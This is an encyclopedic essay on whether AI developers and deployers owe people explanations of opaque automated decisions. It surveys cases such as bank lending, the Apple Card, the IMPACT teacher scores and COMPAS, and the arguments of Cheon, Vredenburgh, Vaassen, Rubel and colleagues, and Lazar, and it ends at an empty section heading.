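# Whether AI developers have a moral duty to make their systems understandable and open

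## What it means to say that developers owe transparency

Many philosophers, computer scientists and public bodies hold that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems have a moral duty to understand how those systems work and to be open about them. Understanding a system is also good engineering, but calling it a moral duty means that a developer who owes someone an account of the system's output, and fails to give it, wrongs that person. Most discussions of the duty involve three parties: the developer, the organisation that builds or trains a system; the deployer, the organisation that uses it to decide or act, such as a bank, hospital or public agency; and the decision subject, the person about whom the deployer decides.

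The standard example is lending. *We are all black boxes*, by Rannisto and Turunen, describes how Turunen, a data scientist, applied for a car loan at the Finnish bank Osuuspankki, which uses automated decision-making as the first step in granting loans. The bank turned him down, and the system gave no reason. When he called customer service, as the bank had instructed, the agent could only read from a script: "the machine makes an overall assessment using data". Someone else at the bank may have known more. But suppose nobody did, because the model was too complicated for anyone there to understand.

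If Turunen then asks the bank to explain, he could be asking any of four questions. He may want to know which data the model uses and how it turns them into a score. He may want to know which facts about him counted against him. He may only want to know what would have changed the result, such as a smaller loan or one debt fewer. Or he may want to know whether the rule is justified. The bank could truthfully tell him that it refused him because his debts were too high for his income, and he could still wonder whether that was a fair reason.

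People can get one kind of explanation for an automated decision without getting others, as happened with Apple's credit card. In November 2019 a customer complained on Twitter that Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, had offered him a credit limit twenty times his wife's although the couple filed joint tax returns, and that a customer service agent could not tell him why. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), when the regulator asked, the bank could name the factors behind its decision on each person who had complained to the Department, such as credit score, debts, income and missed payments. The bank could therefore explain the results, but the customers did not have that explanation. The Department also ran a regression, a statistical comparison of outcomes for similar applicants, on data from nearly 400,000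 New Yorkers and found no unlawful discrimination. This only partly answers whether the decisions were justified, since a lawful rule may still be a poor one. In June 2020 Apple and the bank began giving some refused applicants step-by-step instructions for winning approval, such as paying down debt. More than 70,000 people enrolled, and they learned what would change the result but not how the model computed it.

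### Opacity and the words around it

A system is opaque when people cannot explain its outputs. In a 2016 article on machine learning, Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources. The first is secrecy, as when a bank or its supplier knows the rule for approving loans but does not disclose it. The second is lack of training, since most loan applicants could not read the code even if it were public. The third is complexity, which prevents experts from understanding the system too. A modern model adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until its predictions fit the data, and nothing in that process makes the settings correspond to the concepts people reason with, such as "steady job" or "too much debt". *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon 2025) treats complexity as the fundamental kind of opacity because it leaves even the engineers unable to understand the system.

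The remedies differ. A company can end secrecy by deciding to, and someone can make up for an applicant's lack of training by explaining the rule in plain language. Disclosure does nothing about complexity, because a bank could publish every number inside its model and neither the applicant nor the bank would understand it any better. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *What we informationally owe each other*, give a different list, which includes deliberate obscurity alongside complexity and trade secrets. Obscurity deserves its own entry because a firm can make a rule hard to find without keeping it secret, for example by putting it in forty pages of terms and conditions.

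Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model's internal workings produce its outputs. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read directly. One example is a short list of rules that refuses a loan to anyone who has missed two payments in the past year and approves everyone else. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021) write in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* that with such a model, "the model and the explanation of it are the same".

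An explanation is an account of why a system or institution produced a given result, addressed to a particular audience, so one that satisfies a statistician may not satisfy a borrower. When nobody can read the model, people rely on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method or the model itself produces after the fact. Such an explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not report what actually produced the output. If the model marked Turunen down for his postcode but the bank told him that his income was too low, he would have a plausible explanation and might spend a year raising his income for nothing.

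Transparency is the disclosure of how a system works, how the developer made it and how the deployer uses it. A transparent system may still not be interpretable, since a developer can release millions of parameters that no one can read. A system can also be interpretable but not transparent, as when a bank keeps a two-line rule secret. Disclosing how a system was made also has limits. In an example from Kim and Doshi-Velez, people who learn that a self-driving car was trained in sunny places know to check how it drives in snow, but they still don't know whether it is safe there.

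Someone is accountable for a decision when they must answer to others for it, and those others can question it, correct it or impose consequences. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) adopt three phases of accountability from earlier work. First, the party that acted gives information about its conduct. The other party then questions it and hears its defence, and finally reaches a judgment, which may bring a sanction or a remedy. Turunen's telephone call failed in the first phase because the agent had no information to give.

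Writers do not keep to these meanings. Cranefield and Oren cite a review of 217 articles that found 113 different conceptions of accountability for non-governmental organisations alone. Kim and Doshi-Velez define accountability as being able to find out whether a system behaves as promised, but an auditor could do that in private without anyone ever answering to a borrower. Writers also often use "transparent" to mean simply the opposite of "opaque", which does not distinguish disclosure from understanding. Two people may therefore agree that AI must be "transparent and accountable" but want different things from the bank.

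### From a technical goal to a duty

Developers benefit from making models interpretable, because engineers find faults more easily in a system they understand and customers buy more readily from a company they trust. But if these benefits were the only reasons to do it, a developer could decide they were not worth the effort, and nobody outside the company would have grounds for complaint. Cheon argues that although more trust is good for business, this creates no moral obligation, since people can trust what does not deserve it. Anyone who says that developers have a *duty* of transparency has to answer six questions.

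1. Who owes it?
2. To whom do they owe it?
3. What exactly do they owe?
4. On what ground?
5. How weighty is the duty?
6. What may it cost?

A lender often did not build the model it uses, and it cannot pass on an explanation that the supplier never gave it, so it is hard to say who owes transparency. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority. Outside suppliers accounted for 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), reports that only 24% of firms said they understood such outside systems in depth, and that 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. Only about a hundred firms completed the full survey, and their answers were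 self-reported.

A claim right places a matching duty on someone else. If Turunen has a claim right to an explanation, the bank owes it to him, he can demand or waive it, and the bank wrongs him by refusing. A developer might instead have a duty to publish safety information only because publication does good overall, in which case a failure to publish would not wrong any particular person. The difference matters for the Apple Card, where the issuing bank gave its reasons to the regulator. If the customers had a claim right of their own, satisfying the regulator did not fulfil the bank's duty to them.

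The four questions from the loan case correspond to four possible duties for developers, some of which may be impossible to fulfill. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the kind of explanation we have moral reasons to want is difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so if Taylor is right, a defender of the duty has to argue instead for something that developers and deployers can do, such as building a simpler model or not using the opaque one for important decisions.

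The ground of a duty is the reason it exists, and views about the ground of this one divide mainly over whether explanations are valuable in themselves or as a means to something else. If explanations matter only because they help people catch errors, any method that catches as many errors can replace them, and the duty lapses where explanations catch none. If giving reasons is part of treating a person with respect, the bank owes Turunen its reasons even when they will change nothing. Philosophers have proposed several ends that explanation might serve. One is informed self-advocacy, Kate Vredenburgh's term for people's ability to represent their interests to decision-makers, plan around rules and contest mistakes. Another is human agency, people's ability, alone or together, to form aims, make choices and change what happens to them. Behrends, Basl and Grant, in *What we owe to decision-subjects*,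 observe that no explanation of why transparent systems are morally preferable has won wide acceptance. They propose that decision-makers owe decision subjects "duties of consideration", which govern both what decision-makers take the trouble to know and what they do, and that using an opaque system sometimes violates these duties.

Hardly anyone thinks the duty is absolute. A pro tanto duty, by contrast, has real weight but can give way to other moral reasons. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should miss it to help at a road accident, but the promise still counts, so they owe the friend an apology. The weight of a duty is separate from the burden of keeping it. Even a weighty duty may give way if the burden is great enough, and the developer is not the only one who bears it. If a bank replaces an accurate but opaque model with a readable one that makes more mistakes, some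 of the burden falls on borrowers whom the old model would have judged correctly.

### Explicability as a principle

Explainability became a named principle of AI ethics when a committee of twelve experts compared six existing statements of AI ethics, which contained 47 principles in total. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) reports that most of these principles fitted under the four headings used in medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice. One concern did not fit, and the documents had different names for it. The Asilomar principles of 2017 called it "transparency", a House of Lords committee called it "intelligibility", and a European advisory group called it "accountability". The committee combined them as "explicability", which consists of intelligibility ("how does it work?") and accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?").

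Floridi and colleagues argue that the other four principles depend on explicability. People cannot tell whether AI does good or harm unless they understand its effects. They cannot sensibly choose to delegate a decision without knowing how the system would act in their place, and they cannot hold anyone responsible for a bad outcome without some idea of why it happened. In these arguments, explicability is valuable as a means, but different aims require different information. Records of outcomes may be enough to show harm, whereas assigning responsibility for a refused loan requires an explanation of that refusal. The committee recommended explanations of individual decisions, saying that people should be able to get "a factual, direct, and clear explanation" of how a system reached a socially significant decision.

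Official bodies soon followed. In 2019 the European Commission issued its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which list explicability as one of four ethical principles. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted a recommendation on AI that year that also called for trustworthy systems.

Cheon points out that Floridi and colleagues never said whether the principle of explicability was a strict command, a recommendation, or a ban on opaque systems in certain settings. Cheon treats it as a prima facie duty, an older name for what most philosophers now call a pro tanto duty. It applies in morally significant situations, and Cheon concentrates on those in which an algorithm helps to assess someone's capacities or character, with consequences for that person's life. Nobody owes the public an explanation of how AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, picks its moves. Developers carry the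 duty first, because only they can directly make an algorithm explicable. The organisations that commission a system must require developers to make it explicable, and regulators must ensure that this happens.

Cheon accepts that accuracy in medical diagnosis, speed in an emergency, the privacy of job applicants, and fairness can outweigh the duty. Fairness can do so when a simple model uses a feature that closely tracks race or gender. This is the weakest example, since a complex model can use the same feature and make its use harder to see. Cheon also holds that any such trade-off is legitimate only if the people the system affects accept it, a condition few lenders could claim to meet.

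The main proposal is that explicability has two sides, which earlier writers had treated as rivals. One side concerns the professionals who use an algorithm. If software reports skin cancer without giving reasons, the doctor has no good way to decide whether to accept the result, yet must answer for it to the patient. An explanation restores the doctor's control. In 2019, Scott Robbins held that this was the whole purpose of explanation, and concluded that explanations should go to the people who use the algorithm. He argued that a borrower who is refused a loan because of a high debt-to-income ratio, and is told so, usually lacks the knowledge to judge whether that was a proper reason, and so gains no control over the decision.

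The other side concerns the trust of the people subject to a decision. Trust differs from reliance in that it can be betrayed. On the account Cheon borrows from the philosopher Karen Jones, a trustworthy party must be competent and must also respond to the fact that someone is counting on it. Software can be competent, but only the people and institutions around it can be responsive, and Cheon argues that they cannot show that a decision was fair if nobody can find out what it was based on. Cheon replies to Robbins that control is not the only purpose of explanation, and that a borrower may need an explanation even if it is not enough to judge the bank.

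The reply is sound as far as it goes, but the argument from trust has a gap. Cheon accepts that people may justifiably trust a pill whose workings nobody understands, provided that trials have proved it safe and effective and that people know when to take it. That trust is reasonable because competent people ran the tests, and the patient need not follow them. By the same reasoning, a borrower who understood nothing about a bank's model could justifiably trust the bank because an inspector had examined the model, as New York's regulator examined the Apple Card. Cheon has shown that somebody must be able to check the grounds for a decision, but showing that the bank owes those grounds to the borrower requires a further argument about what the borrower could do with them or what respect for the borrower requires.

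## The view that explanations are owed to the people decided about

A borrower who knew the reasons for a bank's decision could plan the next application, contest a mistake, or argue that the bank should change its rule. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* argues that people have a moral right to explanations because of uses like these. She opens with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which police officers arrest Josef K. without knowing the charge. The authorities execute him a year later, and he never learns what he is supposed to have done or how the process works.

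Her real case comes from Washington, D.C., where only eight per cent of eighth-grade pupils were at grade level in mathematics when the city set out to improve its schools. The city introduced IMPACT, a teacher-scoring system built by the company Mathematica Policy Research, and used the scores to decide whom to dismiss. Vredenburgh dates this to 2009. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*, give 2007, and report that the city fired roughly the lowest-scoring 2 per cent of teachers in 2010 and 5 per cent in 2011. The model was complicated and the company treated it as its property, so the dismissed teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher who had colleagues among them, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

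### The argument from self-advocacy

Vredenburgh takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that a right limits the discretion of people or institutions because unlimited discretion would have unacceptable results. Freedom of association, for instance, stops powerful people from deciding whom others may meet. Because such limits burden decision-makers and sometimes third parties, a proposed right has to pass three tests. It must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, it must do so better than the alternatives would, and its burden must be tolerable, which for Vredenburgh means that nobody could reasonably reject the arrangement. She applies the tests by comparing the complaints people would have if the right did not exist with those they would have if decision-makers had to honour it.

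The interest is informed self-advocacy, which Vredenburgh divides into representation, agency and accountability. People exercise representation when, for instance, they comment on a proposed rule. It matters partly because they usually know their own interests better than an official does. Agency concerns future decisions. Someone who wants a certain post needs to know which qualifications it requires, perhaps years ahead. Accountability concerns past decisions that were mistaken or unfair and that someone ought to put right. Agency depends on accountability, since it makes little sense to spend three years on a qualification if a clerical error could cancel it and nobody would correct the error.

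Josef K. has none of these abilities, and Vredenburgh thinks this is why his story is so horrible. His punishment is arbitrary because he could not have obeyed rules he had no way to learn. It is also inevitable because he cannot contest a charge nobody will tell him.

Vredenburgh limits the need for informed self-advocacy to institutions that are hierarchical and that people cannot avoid. In a hierarchy, some people set rules for others, back them with penalties and use their own judgement in applying them, while knowledge of the rules and the facts is spread across the organisation. Officials can abuse this power, and even well-meaning ones can misjudge what people need. Some institutions are unavoidable because they can coerce people, as a court can. Others distribute goods so important that people cannot realistically opt out, and Vredenburgh includes private bodies among them.

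Vredenburgh's argument is most convincing about punishment. Most people accept that a state may punish someone only if that person had a fair chance to obey the law, and nobody can set out to obey a secret rule. She extends the point to competition for scarce goods, which is unfair if only some competitors know the criteria. This extension is less convincing, because if a model is opaque even to its makers, all the competitors may be equally ignorant. None would then have an advantage, so their complaint would have to be that they cannot plan.

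### Which explanations people need

Vredenburgh distinguishes three types of explanation using the example of Aruna, who fails to collect her friend Myisha from the airport. An intentional explanation gives the reasons Aruna acted on, such as wanting to finish some work. A causal explanation gives whatever caused the failure, which need not be one of her reasons. She may have been ill, for example. A normative explanation gives the reasons that count in favour of what she did, whether or not she had them in mind.

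Vredenburgh holds that people can usually do without intentional explanations, which in the dismissed teachers' case would be an account of what the officials were thinking. For representation and accountability they need normative explanations, which state the relevant rule and the main reasons for it. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, asked the public about repealing net neutrality, the requirement that internet providers treat all data equally. Someone given only that question would have had little to say. American agencies must publish their reasons for a proposed rule so that people can respond to those reasons.

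People need causal explanations for agency, and Vredenburgh wants these to combine the rule with general facts about a population. A bank would tell applicants which kind of debt ratio its rule favours and what tends to make people more likely to repay. It would not have to trace how its model reached one person's score. This approach also discourages gaming. If a ranking of universities counts recreational facilities as a sign of student welfare, a university can climb by building gyms that do nothing for its students. If it knows what causes welfare, it can work on that instead.

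But a model predicts repayment from whatever correlates with it, including factors that don't affect it. A borrower might follow excellent general advice, become more likely to repay, and still be refused a loan because of his postcode. Vredenburgh can answer that the bank must disclose the rule as well as the advice. But this helps the borrower only to the extent that the bank describes the rule accurately.

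Of the four things Turunen might have asked the Finnish bank, this right covers how the rule works in general and whether it is justified, along with some guidance on improving his chances. His claim to know which facts about him counted is weaker. Vredenburgh thinks that claim is stronger in societies where credit decides more of a person's prospects, and weaker where banks use a variety of scoring models, because no single set of criteria then matters as much.

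A critic could reply that people need only evidence of wrongdoing, which is easier to produce than an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified for all of them, but every employer rejected him after a personality test. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the responsible federal agency without an explanation from any employer. Vredenburgh answers that most people in Behm's position do not have a lawyer for a father and would not have known that they had grounds to complain. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score probably does not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the score is a doubtful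 sign of it.

This reply shows that most people cannot do much with bare evidence. It does not quite show that they need an explanation, because the difference between Behm and the others was a lawyer. If everyone had one, evidence might be enough for accountability. It would still not be enough for agency, since a lawyer could use it to show that a test discriminates but not to tell an applicant what to study. Vredenburgh herself says that Behm's case does not establish that employers must explain most of their decisions.

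### What the right would cost

Vredenburgh considers a dilemma in which a simple explanation may leave out what matters, while a detailed one is useless to anyone who cannot afford an expert. A decision-maker could tailor each explanation to its recipient, but would then have to collect a great deal of data about everyone, document every small step and pay people to present the results.

She replies that decision-makers owe only a high-level description of how inputs relate to outcomes, which the philosopher Kathleen Creel calls functional transparency. They need not explain the code or reconstruct a particular run of the program. If a model is too complex to describe directly, engineers can build a simpler one with explicit rules and check whether the two give the same outputs on new cases. The bank could then keep the complex model for its accuracy and use the simple one to explain its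 decisions.

To show how much a general description can achieve, she cites the Australian government's automated search for welfare overpayments. The system spread each person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights of the year, so people with seasonal work seemed to have earned money in fortnights when they had earned little or none, and the government sent them mistaken debt notices. Once public campaigns had publicized the method, people could correct the mistakes without an explanation of their own case. But this rule was simple arithmetic that anyone could check against their payslips. A rough summary of a model with thousands of inputs would not allow such a check, because a person whose result did not fit the summary could not tell whether the model or the summary was wrong.

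Vredenburgh also wants institutions to provide free experts and advocates. When Indiana automated its welfare applications in a pilot scheme, people received refusals for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature or document was missing. Caseworkers used to explain the rules and sometimes fight for the applicant, much as a union representative does for an employee. An expert who knows how an institution works can help many people without studying each decision from scratch, and can notice patterns that no single applicant could see, such as several employers repeatedly rejecting people like Behm.

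Even a high-level description may not be possible for some models. For these, Vredenburgh's answer depends on the stakes. The right does not apply when little is at stake. When the stakes are high, an institution that imposes harms or distributes things to which people are entitled may not use an opaque procedure that gives them no chance to understand how to comply. If it distributes benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough, provided that the competitors are equally well placed to use it. The free expert could itself be an AI system. American law already draws a similar line. A lender must give its principal reasons for every refusal of credit, whereas an employer has to justify its hiring practices only when there is evidence of discrimination.

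Dismissal is a harm, so by this test Washington should not have used IMPACT unless it could describe the rules to its teachers. Vredenburgh adds that an explanation achieves little without an appeals process in which to use it. Sometimes a society also does better to create more ways of obtaining a scarce good than to advise people on how to succeed at the only one.

Cordasco and Véliz argue that self-advocacy cannot by itself ground a general right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases there is no such right.

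### Trust, autonomy and understanding

Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, point out that a customer who agrees to a company's use of her data cannot know what she is agreeing to, because algorithms use data in ways that nobody foresaw. Her consent is incomplete unless something assures her that the company deserves her trust. They argue that a company's readiness to explain itself afterwards helps to give that assurance in a way that nothing else does, and that the ideal of informed consent therefore already includes a right to explanation.

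They divide this right into a right to a remedial explanation, for someone whom a company's system has harmed or wronged and who wants redress, and a right to an updating explanation, for someone deciding whether to opt out. One of their examples is the American retailer Target, which worked out from a schoolgirl's online activity that she was pregnant and sent her coupons for baby clothes, which surprised her father. They also hold that the wife in the Apple Card dispute should have been told how the system worked in general and which features had affected her own credit limit.

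The claim that explanation is unique is questionable, because an independent audit can also give customers grounds for trust, as trials do for Cheon's pill. The argument also applies most naturally to people who have agreed to something, so it accounts for what Target owes a shopper better than for what a court owes Josef K., who never consented.

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, imagines a system whose only fault is opacity. A government fills all its jobs using an algorithm called GOV-1, which chooses better candidates than any committee or rival program. GOV-1 is fair, people trust it, the government answers for its mistakes, and applicants can demand to be considered through a procedure without AI as well. But it is unclear how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who wants a government career cannot tell whether to work for high grades or go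 on an international exchange, and so cannot sensibly compare that career with raising a family or learning the sitar. Vaassen concludes that even when every decision is right, opacity can undermine autonomy, meaning people's ability to shape their lives according to their own goals.

Vaassen thinks that to get that ability back, students need to know which changes in an application reliably change the result, and can ignore tiny or fragile effects. They would not need the mathematics of GOV-1. They would need several options, because the smallest change by the algorithm's measure may be the hardest for a particular person. For example, moving house can be harder than finding a better-paid job.

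GOV-1 is a good test of the view that audits and appeals can replace explanation, since it has both and the student still cannot plan. But uncertainty about other people's judgement does not always wrong anybody. A prize jury does not wrong a novelist if neither she nor its members can say what they will like. GOV-1 is troubling because it controls every job of a certain kind, and Vredenburgh's restriction to institutions that people cannot avoid captures this.

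Rubel and colleagues also appeal to autonomy, but they separate the ability to act, or practical agency, from the ability to understand. Practical agency was at stake when Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost a chance of a job at the Red Cross because ChoicePoint, a background-check company, had confused her with an Illinois woman who had the same name and faced a drug charge. At least ten other companies held inaccurate reports on her. Once she knew how the mistake arose, she could warn the next employer or insist on a more careful search. Rubel and colleagues argue that people have a claim to information when a system has restricted what they can do in an important part of life and the information would help them correct or soften the effect. The claim is stronger if the system makes errors while purporting to judge people on things they are responsible for. They add a separate claim to have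 false data corrected, because one company refused as a matter of policy to change its records, however clearly Taylor showed that they were wrong.

In 2015 an accident left Carmen Arroyo's son Mikhail unable to speak, walk or care for himself, and she wanted him to live with her. The manager of her apartment complex screened him with a product called CrimSAFE, which reported a disqualifying criminal record but not the date, nature or outcome of any charge. No court had ever convicted him of a crime. The manager refused to let him move in, and Arroyo learned the reason too late to do anything useful with it.

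Rubel and colleagues hold that Arroyo still had a claim to know. They base this claim on cognitive agency, the ability to understand important facts about one's own life and decide what to make of them. The philosopher Thomas Hill argued that even a kind lie can wrong the person who believes it, whether or not it changes what she does, because it stops her from understanding her situation. Rubel and colleagues extend this argument to withholding information. In their view, Arroyo was entitled to know that an automated system had screened her son and had ignored his present condition, and to judge the process for herself.

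Under IMPACT, a large part of each teacher's score came from a value-added model, which tries to isolate the teacher's contribution to pupils' results in annual tests. The American Statistical Association has warned that most studies attribute only about 1 to 14 per cent of the variation in test scores to teachers, and that these models have large errors even with several years of data. In Washington's poorest ward, 88 per cent of students came from low-income families. Rubel and colleagues conclude that teachers could not reasonably endorse the system, because it put their jobs at risk over unreliable scores that partly reflected their pupils' poverty. Even a perfect explanation would not have made the dismissals just, although it would have helped the teachers to prove that the scores were flawed.

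### Whether machines make a difference

Some philosophers base the right to an explanation on deliberative agency, the ability to reach judgements and carry out plans for reasons of one's own. A patient whose doctor recommends surgery needs to know the doctor's reasons before she can decide whether to agree. If software read her scan, she may also need the doctor's reasons for relying on it, but a technical account of how it works would not help her much. On this view people have a right to an explanation when the missing knowledge matters to their central plans or beliefs and some person or institution is responsible for providing it.

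These conditions do not mention machines, and the philosophers who propose them defend what they call the symmetry thesis, that a decision does not call for an explanation merely because a machine made it. Nobody demands an explanation when a navigation system picks a route home, for example. But if an overworked doctor rings a patient to say that she needs heart surgery and gives no reasons, the patient is no better placed than if a computer had sent the message. The philosophers add that no machine decides entirely alone, since people built it, chose its data and put it to use, and those people can answer for it.

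The thesis fits Vredenburgh's argument, which covers any opaque bureaucracy, including one without computers, such as Kafka's court. If the thesis is correct, developers do not owe explanations simply because they make AI. Automated decisions would call for explanation more often only because people tend to understand them less. Rubel and colleagues agree that their principles also apply to human institutions, but note that people have long experience of other people's limits and arbitrary habits and know much less about the failings of software. That is a reason to tell people more about an automated decision, but it would weaken as they became used to such systems.

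### Where the grounds disagree

Suppose a bank correctly refuses a loan to a retired man, who accepts the decision and will never borrow again. By Vaassen's argument, he had a claim to know the criteria while he was preparing to apply, but an explanation now would give him no new options. By Kim and Routledge's, the bank would owe him a remedial explanation only if the refusal had harmed or wronged him, though he might want an updating one before deciding whether to leave his data with the bank. Vredenburgh's right protects everyone subject to the institution, whether or not they mean to use it, so the bank must still make its rule and its reasons available to him, even though he has little use for them.

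Cognitive agency gives the man who was refused the loan a claim to an explanation for his own sake, because the loan mattered in his life and he may want to understand why he did not get it. It is less clear whether deliberative agency supports his claim, since none of his plans depends on the explanation. But the philosophers who rely on deliberative agency compare withholding reasons with lying, and a lie about the refusal would wrong him even if he never acted on it.

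The reason explanations are owed affects who should receive them and how much they must contain. A bank that owed explanations only because they are useful could reserve them for customers who appeal or mean to apply again. A duty based on cognitive agency can't be restricted in this way, and it doesn't depend on evidence that explanations help people to plan or to win appeals. But Rubel and colleagues say that cognitive agency requires only enough information for people to make up their own minds about what happened. A developer might provide that in a few honest sentences, without making its model interpretable.

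The grounds also differ in scope. Targeted advertising falls within Kim and Routledge's right because it uses people's data in ways they did not foresee. A single advert would normally be too trivial to fall within Vredenburgh's right. Rubel and colleagues likewise exclude music recommendations and suggested routes, and regard insurance premiums and air fares as borderline. A duty grounded in deliberative agency also applies outside institutions, so even a partner who comes home late may owe a reason. Vredenburgh leaves open how much of the labour market her right covers, which is awkward because much of her argument concerns jobs.

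A person can have a claim to an explanation even when the decision is not about them. Rubel and colleagues discuss Latanya Sweeney's finding that Google searches for names associated with Black people more often brought up adverts suggesting an arrest record. They argue that white people, who had little personal stake, still had a claim as citizens to know about this.

Vredenburgh's right is a claim right against decision-makers. In Washington the school system made the decisions and Mathematica built the model, so on this argument the teachers have a claim against the city but not the company. Vredenburgh suggests that the right is a reason to reconsider the intellectual property law that protects opaque models. Such a reform would affect developers indirectly. Arroyo's case shows that something like it is needed. The apartment manager could not have explained the refusal, because CrimSAFE's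 supplier had passed on a verdict and no details. But Washington could have respected its teachers' right without Mathematica's help, by not using IMPACT, so a further argument is needed to show that a developer must make explanation possible.

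## The view that openness is owed to the public by those who hold power

American courts use COMPAS, a secret program owned by the company Northpointe, to help decide which defendants to detain before trial. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar points out that influencing such decisions in many parts of the country once required going through the legislature or the courts. Northpointe's chief executive can now influence them by telling the company's engineers to adopt one measure of fairness instead of another.

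Vredenburgh's right is one that people hold against decision-makers. Northpointe does not decide any defendant's case, so the right gives defendants a claim against the court but not against the company. Lazar's argument covers the company as well, because it bases the duty to explain on holding power. On this view, those who hold power owe explanations mainly to citizens as a group rather than to individual defendants, and they owe them even if no defendant asks for one.

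### Lazar's argument

The argument has five premises.

1. Governments and companies use opaque computer systems to exercise power over people, and in particular to govern them.
2. Power over other people is objectionable unless something justifies it, because it threatens their freedom, their equality with the powerful and their joint control of their society.
3. When the stakes are high, a good purpose is not normally enough to justify governing people. Those who govern must also follow proper procedures ("procedural legitimacy") and must have the right to govern ("proper authority").
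4. They meet these two standards only if the people they govern can find out that they do. This is the publicity requirement.
5. People can find this out only if those who govern can explain how they make decisions and who authorised them to.

It follows that those who govern owe explanations to the community.

Lazar uses "power" to mean one-way control, the ability to shape other people's prospects, options or attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Governing means settling, applying and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. Governments do this when they screen visa applicants, and social media companies do it when they remove posts. The effect on each person may be small. Whether a platform promotes one particular post hardly matters, but its policy on which posts to promote can alter a country's public debate.

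The third premise explains why people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator. Proper procedure means those in power stay within set limits, follow rules that people know in advance, treat like cases alike, and answer to people who can challenge and eventually replace them. For Lazar, proper authority comes from democratic authorisation.

The fourth premise is the most disputable, although part of the case for it is straightforward. Nobody can hold officials to a procedure without knowing whether they followed it. People who do not know what they are authorising have hardly authorised it, just as uninformed consent is doubtful consent, and they cannot withdraw authority from someone they do not know has it. But Lazar also claims that publicity is part of what legitimacy and authority are. He imagines a town that uses a computer to pick a hundred special litter constables at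 random, in secret, and keeps no record. A constable who orders someone to pick up a wrapper has no way to prove her appointment. Lazar thinks the town has tried and failed to give her authority.

Some philosophers hold, on the contrary, that a government can be legitimate even if ordinary observers cannot tell that it is. If officials counted the votes honestly and a fire then destroyed every ballot and record, the winner would arguably still have the right to govern. Likewise, the constable may have authority that nobody yet has reason to recognise. A duty would still be supported by the weaker premise that people who cannot check how others use power cannot correct its abuse, but then any other reliable way of checking could replace explanation.

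Suppose a government refuses a visa to someone who does not qualify, but uses a procedure that nobody authorised. The applicant may have no complaint, since the decision was right, but Lazar argues that everyone else does, because citizens together have the right to determine who exercises power over them and how. This makes the duty harder to escape than one owed to individuals. Turunen could tell his bank that it need not explain why it refused him, but he could not release it from a duty to everybody else.

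The duty is lighter in another way, because those who govern need not explain every decision. They must be able to explain their system on request, or supply the materials for an explanation, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen could follow. Lazar also answers the worry that people will game any rule they know. Where secrecy is necessary, as with a search engine or an army, the powerful can explain themselves to the public's representatives, even in a secure room. Citizens would then have to trust those representatives, which is less than the publicity requirement seemed to guarantee them.

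### Publicity in Kant and Rawls

Immanuel Kant proposed in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its principle could not survive being made public. One of his examples is a large state that wants to annex a small neighbour because the neighbour's land divides its own. If it announced this policy, the small states would unite against it, which Kant took as a sign that the policy was unjust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), the test is hypothetical, so it allows some actual secrecy. Police cannot announce the date of a raid on the mafia, but they can publicly defend the practice of keeping such dates secret. An AI company could defend some secrecy about its security filters in the same way.

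Kant's test is least effective against the most powerful. Kant himself says that a ruler with irresistible power can announce that he will execute rebels, because the announcement would not defeat his purpose. A company with no serious rivals could similarly admit that it trains its models to favour its own products. Kant did not think that passing the test proved a principle just, but this weakness still makes the test a poor basis for a duty on AI companies.

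The American philosopher John Rawls wanted principles of justice that still work when everyone knows them, that tell people clearly what to do, and that allow people to see whether others are complying. He thought institutions should be just and that everyone should be able to recognise that they are. Lazar makes a similar demand of particular decision systems, but differs from Rawls over what the powerful must provide. Rawls held that the state must be able to justify its use of force by reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. An official could meet that standard with an excellent justification that had nothing to do with how the decision was made. Lazar wants an account of how it was actually made, and thinks people may need one most when the decision was unjustified.

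G. A. Cohen objected to Rawls that justice often requires only a good-faith effort. If a husband refuses to wash up because of his bad back, nobody can verify whether he is doing his share without measuring his pain and comparing all the other chores, yet it would be strange to conclude that justice does not apply to housework. An AI company might similarly claim that it is enough for its staff to try sincerely to do right. But Cohen's example shows only that a principle can be valid when compliance is hard to check. It does not excuse a powerful organisation for refusing checks that are possible.

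### Whether AI companies hold this kind of power

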